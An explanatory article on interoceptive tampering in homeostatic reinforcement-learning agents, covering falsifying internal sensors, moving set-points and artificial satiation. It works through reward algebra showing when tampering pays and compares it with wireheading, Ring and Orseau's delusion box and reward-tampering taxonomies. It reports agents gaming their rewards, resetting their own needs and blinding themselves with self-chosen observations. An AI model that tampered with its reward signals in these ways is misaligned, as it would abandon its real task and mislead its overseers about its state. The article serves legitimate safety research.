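# Interoceptive tampering: how self-regulating agents could falsify their internal sensors, shift their set-points or satisfy their needs artificially

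## How a self-regulating agent is rewarded, and three ways it can tamper with itself

Interoceptive tampering occurs when an artificial agent manipulates the internal signals that determine its own reward. The term applies to self-regulating agents, which are programs or robots whose reward depends on keeping some of their internal variables, such as battery charge or motor temperature, near target values. Interoception means sensing the state of one's own body or machinery. A self-regulating agent can earn reward by looking after itself, as its designers intend, but it may also be able to earn the same reward by falsifying a sensor, moving a target, or giving a sensor a substitute for what the agent needs.

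### The regulation loop

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the total future reward, which can mean accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. Distant rewards usually count for less, because the calculation multiplies them by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after three steps counts as about 0.73.

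In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns reward, such as points in a game or metres walked. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the theory does not explain where an animal's rewards come from. They argue that reward comes from the body's own needs.

A small battery-powered robot shows how this works. Its charge is an internal variable that runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full) and is now 0.4. A gauge serves as the sensor that measures the charge, and a stored number, the set-point, gives the target value, 1.0. Part of the robot's software compares the reading with the set-point to compute the drive, which measures how far the internal state is from its set-points. A drive of zero means no need is outstanding. The software then turns the change in drive into a reward, which the learning component uses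 to adjust its policy and choose an action, such as heading for the charging dock. The action alters the charge, and the loop begins again. The interoceptive channel is the path from the battery, through the gauge, to the software that computes reward.

A thermostat has part of this loop. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a review of learning robots that interact with people, describes how the device measures the room temperature, compares it with a preset value and switches on the air conditioning when the two differ. The thermostat's response is fixed, but the robot has to learn which actions restore its charge, and it may have to use charge to cross a room before it gains any.

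Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave the loop the mathematical form that later work in this line has kept. They treat the internal state as a point in a space with one dimension per regulated variable, and the drive as that point's distance from the set-point:

D(H) = ( Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

H stands for the whole internal state, hᵢ for the present value of variable i and sᵢ for its set-point. The sum runs over all the variables, and the free parameters n and m control how steeply the drive grows as the gaps widen. The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

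r = D(before) − D(after)

With a single variable, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared gap. The robot's gap is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so its drive is 0.36. A full recharge reduces the drive to zero and earns a reward of 0.36. Charging only to 0.7 leaves a drive of 0.09 and earns 0.27, so the first half of the charge earns three times as much as the second. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this property because food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a nearly full one. The reward can also be negative. If the robot's charge drops from 0.4 to 0.3 while it wanders, the drive rises to 0.49 and the reward is −0.13. Overshooting the set-point, which is possible with a variable like temperature, also reduces the reward.

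In the 2014 model, the internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent that reached its set-point could stop acting permanently. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, made the internal state drift all the time, as when a battery drains or a body burns food, so the agent has to keep acting to stay near its set-point.

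### Who builds such agents, and why

Much of this work began as an attempt to explain animal behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin, for example, modelled an experiment in which animals received a cue before injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded, because the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. A simulated agent with a drive-reduction reward learned the same anticipatory response. Yoshida and colleagues list later models in this family of salt appetite, cocaine addiction and the loss of pleasure in eating that can accompany depression.

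Roboticists have a more practical reason, since a machine that works for long periods without human help has to avoid flat batteries and burnt-out motors. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot to keep its joint motors cool. With a 5 kg load at 1 metre per second, a baseline policy overheated and shut down after 19 minutes, while theirs walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out. Their policy receives no temperature reading. The training reward uses a prediction of the temperature each motor is heading for, which responds to torque and joint speed within one cycle of the gait. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a penalty that applies when a motor heats up too fast for the margin left below its maximum temperature.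 Both rewards act on heat directly instead of rewarding a fall in drive, so these robots closely resemble the self-regulating agent described above but don't match it exactly.

The social robot Mini is closer to the textbook case. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes how it keeps artificial hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue low. Its developers trained the model in simulation, then ran it on the physical robot for 300 time steps. Mini's well-being score rose from 50 out of 100 to around 90 and stayed near that level, with occasional dips. The score could not reach 100 because Mini can correct only one deficit at a time while the others grow.

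Two recent proposals go further and recommend interoception as a general design principle for AI. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, argue that agents which monitor an internal state could choose their own goals and cope better with a changing world, for example on space missions with little human supervision. They propose modelling the internal state separately from the external one, limiting how the two affect each other, and deriving the primary reward from the internal state. They expect this to help with old problems in machine learning, such as when to explore and when to exploit what is already known. A hungry animal, for example, goes back to a familiar food source, but once sated it can look around.

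Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a broader set of internal variables, including energy, heat, mechanical strain and the agent's own uncertainty. Each has a preferred range instead of a single set-point, and the agent's reward is its task reward minus a weighted penalty for leaving those ranges. On this view, a battery meter that only logs its readings is telemetry, but it becomes part of an interoceptive system once those readings affect what the agent does. Candia-Rivera also warns that an agent may learn to optimise the internal signals themselves while its task performance, or the welfare of its users, gets worse.

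The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) adds a safety argument for such designs. It holds that in biological brains a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system, and that AI safety researchers should learn from this. If this is right, the safety of these designs depends heavily on the wants staying connected to the conditions they are supposed to track.

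Most of these systems are simulations or research prototypes. Yoshida and colleagues describe a series of increasingly complex simulated agents and cite a single study for the claim that the approach works on real-world systems. Candia-Rivera calls the interoceptive machine framework conceptual and architectural, and says it still lacks full empirical validation. The thermal robots show that a reward tied to an internal variable can produce useful behaviour on hardware, but they are walking robots with a narrow task.

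### Four ways to earn the same reward

Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show an agent in one box receiving reward from an environment in another. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the agent's box represents only the component that learns from reward, not the whole animal or robot. The part that computes the reward, along with the sensors and set-points it relies on, is outside that component but still inside the body. Barto adds that an agent's actions can include releasing a hormone or adjusting a processing parameter, as well as moving.

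The usual convention is that an agent cannot change its reward computation at will. In a physical robot, this is an assumption about wiring and access rights, and it can be wrong. Suppose some of the battery robot's actions can alter its gauge or its stored set-point. The robot then has four ways to reduce its computed drive from 0.36 to zero.

| What the robot does | True charge | Gauge reading | Set-point | Computed drive | Reward |
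|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharges at the dock | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Falsifies the gauge | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Moves the set-point | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Gives the gauge a stand-in for charge | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Only the trip to the dock puts energy into the battery. Equal reward does not make the four actions equally likely, because an agent has to discover an action before it can learn to prefer it, and the actions may differ in the resources they require and in their consequences.

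Sensor falsification changes the reading of an internal variable without changing the variable. The robot overwrites the gauge's output with 1.0, so the software finds no gap, although the battery still holds 0.4. While the false reading lasts, the computed drive stays at zero as the battery runs down, and the reward does not steer the robot towards the dock. A gauge that drifts with age can produce the same error, but the error is tampering only when the agent's own action causes it.

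In a set-point shift, the agent moves its target towards its present state instead of changing the state. Here the robot lowers its stored target from 1.0 to 0.4, and the gauge stays accurate throughout. A smaller shift, to 0.7, would leave a drive of 0.09 and earn 0.27, the same reward as charging to 0.7 would have earned. After the shift to 0.4, the robot still regulates its charge, but around the wrong level. If the charge slips to 0.3, the drive rises to 0.01, which gives the robot a reason to recharge, but only to 0.4.

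Some changes of set-point are legitimate. In allostasis, an agent changes its set-points or acts in advance because it predicts future needs, as when a robot raises its target temperature before going out into the cold. A shift is suspect when it follows the agent's current shortfall, and so cancels the drive, though no forecast of future needs calls for it. The reward alone may not distinguish the two. In the model of Laurencon and colleagues, the agent senses only the gap between each variable and its set-point, much as a person feels hunger without knowing their blood sugar or its ideal value. A shrinking gap looks the same to such an agent whether the state has improved or the target has dropped.

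In artificial satiation, an agent gives a working sensor a substitute for what it needs, so the need registers as met when it is not. Suppose a robot's gauge infers charge from voltage, and the robot holds a small charged cell against the gauge's contacts. The gauge measures that voltage correctly and reads 1.0, but the robot's own battery is no fuller. Keramati and Gutkin describe a similar process in animals. An animal cannot wait for digestion to learn how much a mouthful of food helped, so in their model it estimates the benefit from taste and smell and is rewarded according to that estimate. Its internal state changes only according to what the food actually contains. They explain the appeal of saccharin by its taste, which signals relief from hunger even though it supplies no calories. Their proof that seeking reward amounts to keeping the body stable assumes that such estimates are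 right on average.

Satisfying an agent without meeting its needs does not always harm it. In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) gave different kinds of artificial pleasure to an autonomous robot that had to survive in its environment. They found that even pleasure unrelated to meeting the robot's needs could help it manage those needs and make its behaviour more flexible. The researchers, rather than the robot, had designed the pleasure signals, though.

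Sensor falsification and artificial satiation have identical rows in the table because the reward software receives the same number either way. They differ in where the interference happens, so locking the gauge's output against overwriting would prevent falsification but do nothing about the charged cell.

Some artificial needs are only numbers in memory, with no physical quantity such as battery charge behind them. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a simulated agent with needs of this kind and gave it an action that resets them all to zero. The agent's squared-gap drive limits how much reward its needs can produce in one episode. Metoyer classes the reset as input tampering, which means changing the information a reward function reads while leaving the function itself alone. Because the variable and its reading are the same number in such an agent, a reset leaves no hidden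 shortfall like the one that would eventually strand the battery robot. Any harm has to appear in the task that the needs were there to support.

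## What each kind of tampering pays in theory

A single act of tampering can give the battery robot a reward of 0.36, as much as a full recharge. Over a longer run, the total varies widely with how the designer wrote the reward, because a trick may bring reward only once or at every step for as long as the agent keeps it up. The analysis starts from a theorem that ties reward to stability in an agent that does not tamper. That theorem, the cap on total reward and the equation for estimated effects come from published papers. The battery robot's figures are illustrations calculated from the published definitions, and the analysis of set-point moves rests on those definitions alone.

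### The theorem that links reward to stability

Keramati and Gutkin proved that, for an agent with a drive-reduction reward, collecting reward and staying stable are the same goal. They consider paths that begin at some internal state and end at the set-point, and they compute two totals for each path. The total reward adds up the rewards. The total deviation adds up the drive left after each step. Both totals apply the discount factor, written γ. A few lines of algebra connect them:

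total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total deviation

No action can change D₀, the drive at the start, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1. The path with the highest total reward is therefore the one with the lowest total deviation.

The battery robot illustrates the equation with γ = 0.9. If the robot charges from 0.4 to 0.7 and then to 1.0, it receives rewards of 0.27 and 0.09. Discounting reduces the second reward to 0.081, so the total is 0.351. The drives after the two steps are 0.09 and 0, so the total deviation is 0.09, and the equation gives the same total reward, 0.36 − 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.351. If the robot idles for one step before charging, its total deviation rises to 0.441 and its total reward drops to 0.316.

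The theorem fails without discounting (γ = 1), because the deviation term disappears and every path to the set-point earns the same total reward, D₀. The agent then has no reason to prefer the shortest path over one that lets its state swing to a life-threatening level and back. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

Laurencon and colleagues proved a version for continuous time, in which the value of a policy equals the current drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted deviation. When γ is 0.9, ln(γ) is about −0.105, so more deviation again means less reward. It covers an unlimited future instead of a path that stops at the set-point, so it suits a machine whose battery is always draining. The proof assumes a constant set-point and no random disturbances.

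All of this assumes that the drive accurately measures the agent's condition. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the agent senses its internal state exactly and that its set-point stays fixed, and they suggest that later work could relax both assumptions. When the agent estimates an outcome's benefit in advance, they also require the estimate to be unbiased, so that its errors average out. Sensor falsification violates the first assumption, a set-point shift violates the second, and artificial satiation makes the estimate wrong.

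Falsifying the gauge or shifting the set-point preserves the algebra that links reward to deviation, as long as every change in the computed drive enters the reward. The agent still minimises a total deviation, but it is the deviation its software computes, and the real battery may be running flat. Artificial satiation can also break the algebra, which greatly changes how much reward it yields.

### Falsifying a sensor

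Metoyer worked out how much reward an agent can extract by resetting its own needs. The argument is easiest to follow over three steps, with D₁, D₂ and D₃ standing for the drive after each one. The discounted rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃)

D₁ and D₂ each appear twice, subtracted at the end of one step and added back, with a discount, at the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

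D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γ(1 − γ)D₂ − γ²D₃

Without discounting, the middle terms cancel, leaving only D₀ − D₃ (a telescoping sum). With discounting, part of each middle term remains, but it is always subtracted. Since a drive cannot be negative, the total can never exceed D₀.

Metoyer proves this for episodes of any length, any discount factor up to 1 and every policy. The proof includes policies that tamper, because a reset only sets the drive to zero, a value it could have had anyway. The simulated agent in that study has three needs that start at 0.5 each, so its squared-gap drive starts at 0.75, and the total reward from its needs can't exceed 0.75 in one episode.

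The battery robot's cap is 0.36. Falsifying the gauge earns the whole amount in one step, leaving nothing more to earn. If the false reading later lapses when the true charge has fallen to 0.2, the computed drive jumps from 0 to 0.64 and the robot loses 0.64. Falsifying the gauge again recovers that loss, but switching the false reading on and off produces no net gain.

The cap applies only within a run that has no resets. In Metoyer's set-up, the needs return to their starting level between episodes and the reward does not count that return as a loss, so the agent can earn up to 0.75 again in each new episode.

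#### Why discounting favours tampering early

The agent loses some reward for each step on which the computed drive stays above zero, and it avoids all of this loss only by bringing the drive to zero on the first step. Suppose the dock is three steps away and the battery does not drain on the way. Recharging then earns 0.36 × 0.9³, or about 0.262, while falsifying the gauge immediately earns the full 0.36. The theorem depends on discounting because discounting makes the agent take the shortest path back to its set-point, which is a single write to memory if the robot can write to its own gauge.

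Discounting also shrinks any later loss. Suppose the robot whose false reading lapses at a charge of 0.2 reaches that point ten steps after the tampering. Without discounting, its total is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, the same as if it had let the battery run down with an accurate gauge. With γ = 0.9, the later loss counts as only 0.22 and the total becomes about +0.14. Keramati and Gutkin predict the same preference in animals, which should take an outcome that reduces their deviation before one that increases it.

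#### How much the best policy gains

The gain can be very small. Metoyer computed the best policy for a simplified version of a task in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. When each need grew by 1/160 per step, the best policy reset the needs once, on the first step. At 1/40 per step, it reset them again just before reaching the goal. This timing follows from the formula, in which the drive at an intermediate step lowers the agent's return by only 1 − γ of its discounted value, here one hundredth, but the drive at the end of the episode counts in full.

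Tampering added 0.012 to the total return in the slower case and 0.048 in the faster one, compared with the best route that avoided it. Reaching the goal is worth up to 1.

Abandoning the task was never the best choice at the settings Metoyer checked. An episode that fails the task can earn at most the cap of 0.75. In all 200 layouts sampled in each of two environments, some successful route earned more. In the hardest case, where needs grow fast, that route had to include dropping the key and picking it up again for extra relief, and it earned 0.966 in the worst layout.

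These figures describe the best possible policy, which a learning algorithm may never find, so they cannot predict what a trained agent will do. In Metoyer's training runs, most agents with a free reset action failed the task, although solving it would have earned them more reward.

### Rewarding the change or penalising the level

The cap exists because the reward depends on changes in the drive. A designer could instead subtract the drive itself from the reward at every step, so that the agent keeps losing reward while a need is unmet. Candia-Rivera's interoceptive machine framework is closer to this second design because it applies a weighted penalty for leaving preferred ranges. The learning algorithm of Laurencon and colleagues is also closer to it, because it estimates the accumulated drive directly rather than through the reward.

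Under a level penalty, a false reading benefits the agent at each step. If the robot's charge stays at 0.4, the penalty is 0.36 per step, or 36 over 100 steps without discounting, and falsifying the gauge at the start avoids all of it. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, the discounted penalty avoided is 0.36 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.6, ten times what the same act earns when the reward depends on changes.

Yoshida and colleagues mention a connection with reward shaping, in which a designer adds hints that speed up learning without altering which policy is best. Splitting the drive-reduction reward into two parts shows where the factor of ten comes from:

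D(before) − D(after) = (D(before) − γD(after)) − (1 − γ)D(after)

Over an unlimited run, the first part adds up to the starting drive whatever the agent does, so it can guide learning but doesn't change which behavior is best. The second part is the level penalty multiplied by 1 − γ. The incentives under the two designs therefore differ by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

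If needs were the agent's only source of reward, this factor would not affect its choices, because both designs rank every policy in the same order over an unlimited run. It matters when tampering competes with another source of reward. If the robot had to give up 1 unit of task reward to falsify the gauge, it would lose overall with a reward for change, which gains it only 0.36, but come out ahead with a full-size level penalty, where it saves 3.6. The designer could scale the penalty down to match, but without discounting, the saving would still grow with every step of a long run.

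One advantage of the level penalty is that no sequence of actions can build up a positive total, because its best possible value is zero. A reward for change has no such ceiling if the formula omits some changes, and set-point shifts are an obvious example of what it might omit.

### Moving the set-point

The drive depends on both the internal state and the set-point. Suppose the robot's software computes the drive before a step with the old set-point and the drive after it with the new one. Lowering the set-point from 1.0 to 0.4 then gives a reward of 0.36, and raising it again gives a reward of −0.36. The sum still telescopes, because Metoyer's algebra doesn't require a fixed set-point. The cap therefore still holds, and shifting the set-point can yield a reward of up to 0.36 once, the same as falsifying the gauge.

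The result changes if the software measures both drives against the current set-point. Moving the set-point then doesn't itself change the reward, but the robot can gain reward repeatedly by moving the set-point away, following it, moving it back and following it again.

| What the robot does | Charge afterwards | Set-point afterwards | Reward if moves count | Reward if moves are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
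| Recharges from 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| Lowers the set-point | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Runs the battery down | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| Raises the set-point | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Whole cycle | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | +0.72 |

With exempt moves, the robot gains a reward of 0.72 per cycle, so without discounting its total reward grows without limit. Discounting makes the total finite. If each row of the table takes one step, the total approaches 1.89 with γ = 0.9, about five times the cap, and 18 with γ = 0.99, about fifty times the cap.

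Half of that reward comes from emptying the battery. A robot could earn some of it without visiting the dock, by setting its target to zero and waiting. As the charge drains from 0.4 to 0, the computed drive falls from 0.16 to 0, and the robot receives a reward of 0.16.

A designer might still exempt set-point moves from the reward, because counting them discourages useful ones. Suppose a robot with a charge and set-point of 0.8 is about to cross a long corridor without docks, so it would be sensible to raise the set-point to 1.0. If the move counts, the robot immediately loses 0.04 of reward. It gets the 0.04 back when it charges to the new set-point, but by then discounting has made it worth less. An agent that controlled its own set-point would therefore never raise it for the sake of this reward alone. The exemption removes that obstacle to allostasis, but it also allows the cycle in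 the table.

Fixed set-points may avoid the dilemma in many cases. Yoshida and colleagues say that the need can be defined against a moving set-point, but note that reinforcement learning already takes future outcomes into account. An agent with a fixed target can learn to act before a predicted disturbance, because a small deviation now may prevent a larger one later. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to warm itself before an alcohol injection with a fixed set-point throughout.

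A level penalty also rules out the cycle, because the robot can never earn more than zero by following a target. Instead, it gives the robot an incentive to keep the set-point equal to its current charge, which avoids the penalty at every step.

### Receiving credit for relief that never comes

Artificial satiation can escape the cap even when the set-point is fixed and the gauge is accurate. The reason lies in the estimate that rewards an animal before it has digested its food. Keramati and Gutkin write the estimated effect as K̂ and the effect that the body really receives as K:

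reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

next internal state = H + K

The total behaves as before when the estimate matches the real effect. If they differ, the drive used to calculate the reward at the end of one step is not the drive at the start of the next, so the terms no longer cancel and nothing limits the total.

Suppose the robot's software credits a full recharge as soon as the dock's contacts close, before any current flows. One dock has lost power, but its contacts still close, so K̂ is 0.6 and K is zero. The first contact earns 0.36. On the next step the gauge correctly reads 0.4, so the drive is again 0.36 and a second contact earns the same amount. Ten empty contacts earn 3.6, ten times as much as actually filling the battery.

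A charged cell held against the gauge is also a stand-in for charge, but it rewards the robot only once, because it changes the reading itself and keeps the computed drive at zero. If the robot removed the cell, it would lose the reward it had gained. Reward is unlimited when the software gives credit for an event and then measures the need again.

#### Correcting the estimate

Learning can end these rewards, but their total depends on how fast the agent learns. If each empty contact halves the estimate, K̂ goes from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15, and the rewards are 0.36, 0.27, 0.16 and so on. Without discounting, they add up to 0.96, more than two and a half times the cap. If each contact removes only a tenth of the estimate, the total is about 5.3. Yoshida and colleagues say that the taste signals in such models may be innate, learned by correcting errors, or both. A hard-coded estimate would correspond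 to an innate signal, and a robot that had one would be rewarded for empty contacts indefinitely.

An estimate that is right on average may not be enough if the agent chooses which outcomes to seek. Suppose nine docks out of ten work, and the software has learned one average figure for all of them, a gain of 0.54 per contact from a charge of 0.4. The first contact at any dock gives a reward of about 0.356. At a working dock the battery is then full, so the robot has nothing more to gain. At the dead dock the charge is still 0.4, and the next contact gives 0.356 again. A reward-maximising robot would keep returning to the dead dock, where the estimate is wrong. Keramati and Gutkin's condition therefore has to hold for the outcomes the agent seeks out, and the agent's behaviour can change which outcomes those are.

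#### When different faults look the same

Keramati and Gutkin also analyse food so tasty that it earns a fixed bonus, T, on top of the reward for relieving hunger. They show that, with a squared-gap drive, this bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set-point by T / 2K. It is also equivalent to a sensor that reads the internal state too low by T / 2K.

For a robot with a set-point of 0.8 that charges in units of 0.1, a bonus of 0.02 per unit has the same effect as raising the set-point by 0.1. At a charge of 0.8, one more unit raises the drive by 0.01 but earns the 0.02 bonus, so the robot charges to 0.9. Another unit would raise the drive by 0.03, more than the bonus, so it stops there. A robot with a set-point of 0.9 and no bonus would do the same, and so would one whose gauge read 0.1 too low. Someone who watched only the charging could not tell which fault was present.

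The equivalence also covers cues that supply almost nothing, such as saccharin. As K shrinks towards zero, the shift T / 2K grows without limit, so the agent behaves as though its set-point were infinitely far away, and no number of such cues ever satisfies it.

### Set-points learned from experience

Some agents learn their targets, so their set-points can shift even if they never act to shift them. Research on this comes mainly from active inference, a theory with roots in neuroscience. In active inference, an agent plans its actions so that its observations will match a probability distribution called its prior preferences, while also seeking information about its surroundings. The agent works to bring about the outcomes that have high probability under this distribution.

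Keramati and Gutkin show how such preferences correspond to a drive, D. If the probability of an internal state is proportional to e^(−D), the drive equals the surprise of being in that state, up to a constant. The set-point is then the most probable state. In many models the designer specifies the preferences. If the agent learns them from its own history, a state can become a target simply because the agent has been in it often.

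*Active inference* (2019), which compares active inference with reinforcement learning, demonstrates this on a simulated frozen lake of nine squares. One square holds a frisbee and another is a hole, and the agent cannot leave either once it reaches it. The agent began with no preference between outcomes and learned its preferences by counting how often it observed each one. Some agents kept falling into the hole and came to prefer holes, while others kept finding the frisbee and came to prefer frisbees. When the agent also had to learn how the lake worked, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

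The paper does not regard this as a malfunction, because its standard for success is that an agent learns a consistent pattern of behaviour and keeps to it, even if an observer or the game's designer would have wanted something else. A designer who wants the battery kept full would need a stricter standard.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, extended the method to agents that receive images. They first trained each agent's model to predict its environment, then froze the model and updated only the agent's preferences after every episode. In a small three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to strongly prefer looking at the grey walls. Agents that started next to a wall stayed there.

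Changes in the environment affected how firmly the preferences settled. On a larger frozen lake that never changed, agents that learned preferences over states kept to a small area. When the layout changed every 20 steps, they explored widely. When it changed at every step, they settled again and headed for one of two favourite locations. In another test, agents that lost some of their accumulated counts kept exploring.

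Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that this method takes away the designer's main means of controlling the agent. They advise against using it where control matters, as in autonomous vehicles, unless someone supervises how the agent forms precise preferences. Their agents learned preferences over places, sights and scores, and had no battery to charge or other physical need to meet. The experiments show that learned targets can settle on whatever is familiar, but not that a robot would learn to prefer an empty battery. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) studies how different fixed preferences affect behaviour and leaves gradually learned ones to future research.

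The definitions allow an estimate of how such drift would affect the battery robot. Suppose its set-point moves a tenth of the way towards the current charge after every step, and these moves count in the reward. With γ = 0.9, a robot that sits still at a charge of 0.4 earns a total discounted reward of about 0.252 as its set-point sinks towards that charge. A robot that travels three steps to the dock and then charges to its current set-point earns about 0.294. Without drift, sitting still earns nothing and the trip earns 0.262. Drift therefore cuts the advantage of recharging from 0.262 to 0.042, so a modest penalty for travelling would keep the robot where it is. If it does make the trip, its set-point will have sunk to 0.84 by the time it arrives. Blocking the robot's write access to its set-point would not prevent this, because the designer's learning rule moves the set-point.

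## How this compares with wireheading in standard reinforcement learning

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the reward mechanism instead of doing what the designer wanted to encourage. The name comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through an implanted electrode. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that stores its reward in memory. If the robot can inspect and edit that memory, it can set its reward to the highest possible value without cleaning the floor.

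Such an edit can bring far more reward than doing the intended task. Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017), a JavaScript demonstration of reinforcement learning, includes a grid with a tile that lets a visiting agent alter its sensors. Every later reward then reads as about 10¹⁶, roughly the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely. The battery robot, with its drive-reduction reward, gains at most 0.36 by falsifying its gauge. Some researchers argue that limits of this kind make self-regulating agents safer. That depends partly on whether an agent needs a large reward before it will tamper.

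### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies wireheading with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which applies a function to each observation from the world before the agent receives it. At first the function changes nothing, but each of the agent's actions has one part that acts on the world and another that is a program for the box to run. The agent can therefore replace any observation with one it chooses.

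Ring and Orseau model their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable world consistent with its experience. If such an agent uses the box, it is not because it failed to work out a better plan. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they count as success and how they weigh the future. They present their results as reasoned statements because not all have full proofs.

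#### The reward-seeking agent

This agent observes a reward between 0 and 1, along with other information about the world. It values reward equally at every step up to a fixed horizon. Once it is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

Ring and Orseau calculate how confident is enough. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest behaviour if there is a box. They make assumptions that favour honesty as much as possible. If there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing, while honest behaviour earns the maximum reward of 1. Per step, this gives

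value of trying the box ≥ P × 1

value of honest behaviour ≤ P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The agent is certain to prefer the box once the lower limit for trying it exceeds the upper limit for honesty:

P > P × r̄ + 1 − P

P × (2 − r̄) > 1

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest behaviour earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. At P = 0.7, trying the box is worth at least 0.70 per step, and honesty is worth at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. These assumptions strongly favour honesty, so the agent may switch well below the threshold. For example, if honest behaviour earned 0.5 whether or not the box existed, the agent would switch as soon as P passed 0.5.

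The threshold rises as honest behaviour brings more reward. It is about 0.91 when the average honest reward is 0.9. When that reward is 1, no probability is high enough under the formula, because the box cannot increase the reward. A self-regulating agent at its set-point is in a similar position, since it cannot get any more reward from its needs. But the battery robot's charge keeps falling, and the gain from falsifying its gauge grows from 0.01 at a charge of 0.9 to 0.36 at 0.4 and 0.81 at 0.1. The incentive to tamper is therefore strongest when the robot most needs to recharge.

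#### The goal-seeking agent

The goal-seeking agent earns a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It can earn this only once, and the value halves with every step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal honestly takes six steps, but the box can display the right observations in two. Trying the box is then worth at least P × 2⁻², and honest behaviour is worth at most 2⁻⁶. The agent will use the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁴, or about 6%.

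Of the four, this agent is most like a self-regulating agent with a drive-reduction reward. Its lifetime total can't exceed 1, just as the battery robot's can't exceed its starting drive. It still uses the box because it reaches the same total sooner that way. With discounting, the battery robot has the same reason to falsify its gauge early.

#### The prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents

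The prediction-seeking agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. Many possible worlds contain a delusion box, so the agent makes fewer mistakes learning that there is a box than learning exactly which world it is in. Once it believes in the box, it programs the box to give it inputs that are easy to predict, because real observations could only cause more errors.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Output that it has programmed itself can show at most that its world has a delusion box, because every such world would produce the same output. The agent needs real observations to narrow the possibilities further, so it avoids using the box constantly, although it may use it occasionally. This argument applies to a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. Ring and Orseau expect a version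 that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly.

The knowledge seeker resists the box because its success depends on the outside world. That doesn't make it a useful worker, since it would clean a floor or charge a battery only to gain information. The analysis also treats all four agents as immortal, so none of them risks dying by using the box. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption later in their paper.

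#### What the agent can still see

The reward seeker replaces only the reward and leaves the rest of its observation intact. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, but note that the agent, unlike a person, can still reason and take in information. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them to the real world.

If the battery robot's reward software and the component that chooses its actions use the same gauge, a false reading leaves the robot unable to tell whether it has enough charge to cross a room. With separate gauges, the robot can falsify the one used for reward and plan with the other. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about tampering in general. Using the same observations for reward and for choosing actions somewhat reduces the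 incentive to tamper, because the agent may need accurate information, and separating them removes this disincentive.

### Which part of the system the agent alters

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. Both target the implemented reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward. In reward-function tampering, the agent interferes with the program, its output or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent changes only the information the program reads. The delusion box and the reset in Metoyer's study are both examples of input tampering.

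A grid world with rocks and diamonds illustrates the difference between tampering with the reward function and tampering with observations. The agent pushes objects into a goal area, and the designer wants only diamonds there. In one version, the agent can stand on two tiles to switch whether each diamond and each rock adds to the reward or subtracts from it. Its best policy is to make both add to the reward and then push everything into the goal area. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if it had taped pictures to its camera. It earns the most by filling its view with them and walking to the goal area. This agent doesn't have to move any real diamonds, whereas the one that alters its reward function still does physical work, but on the wrong task.

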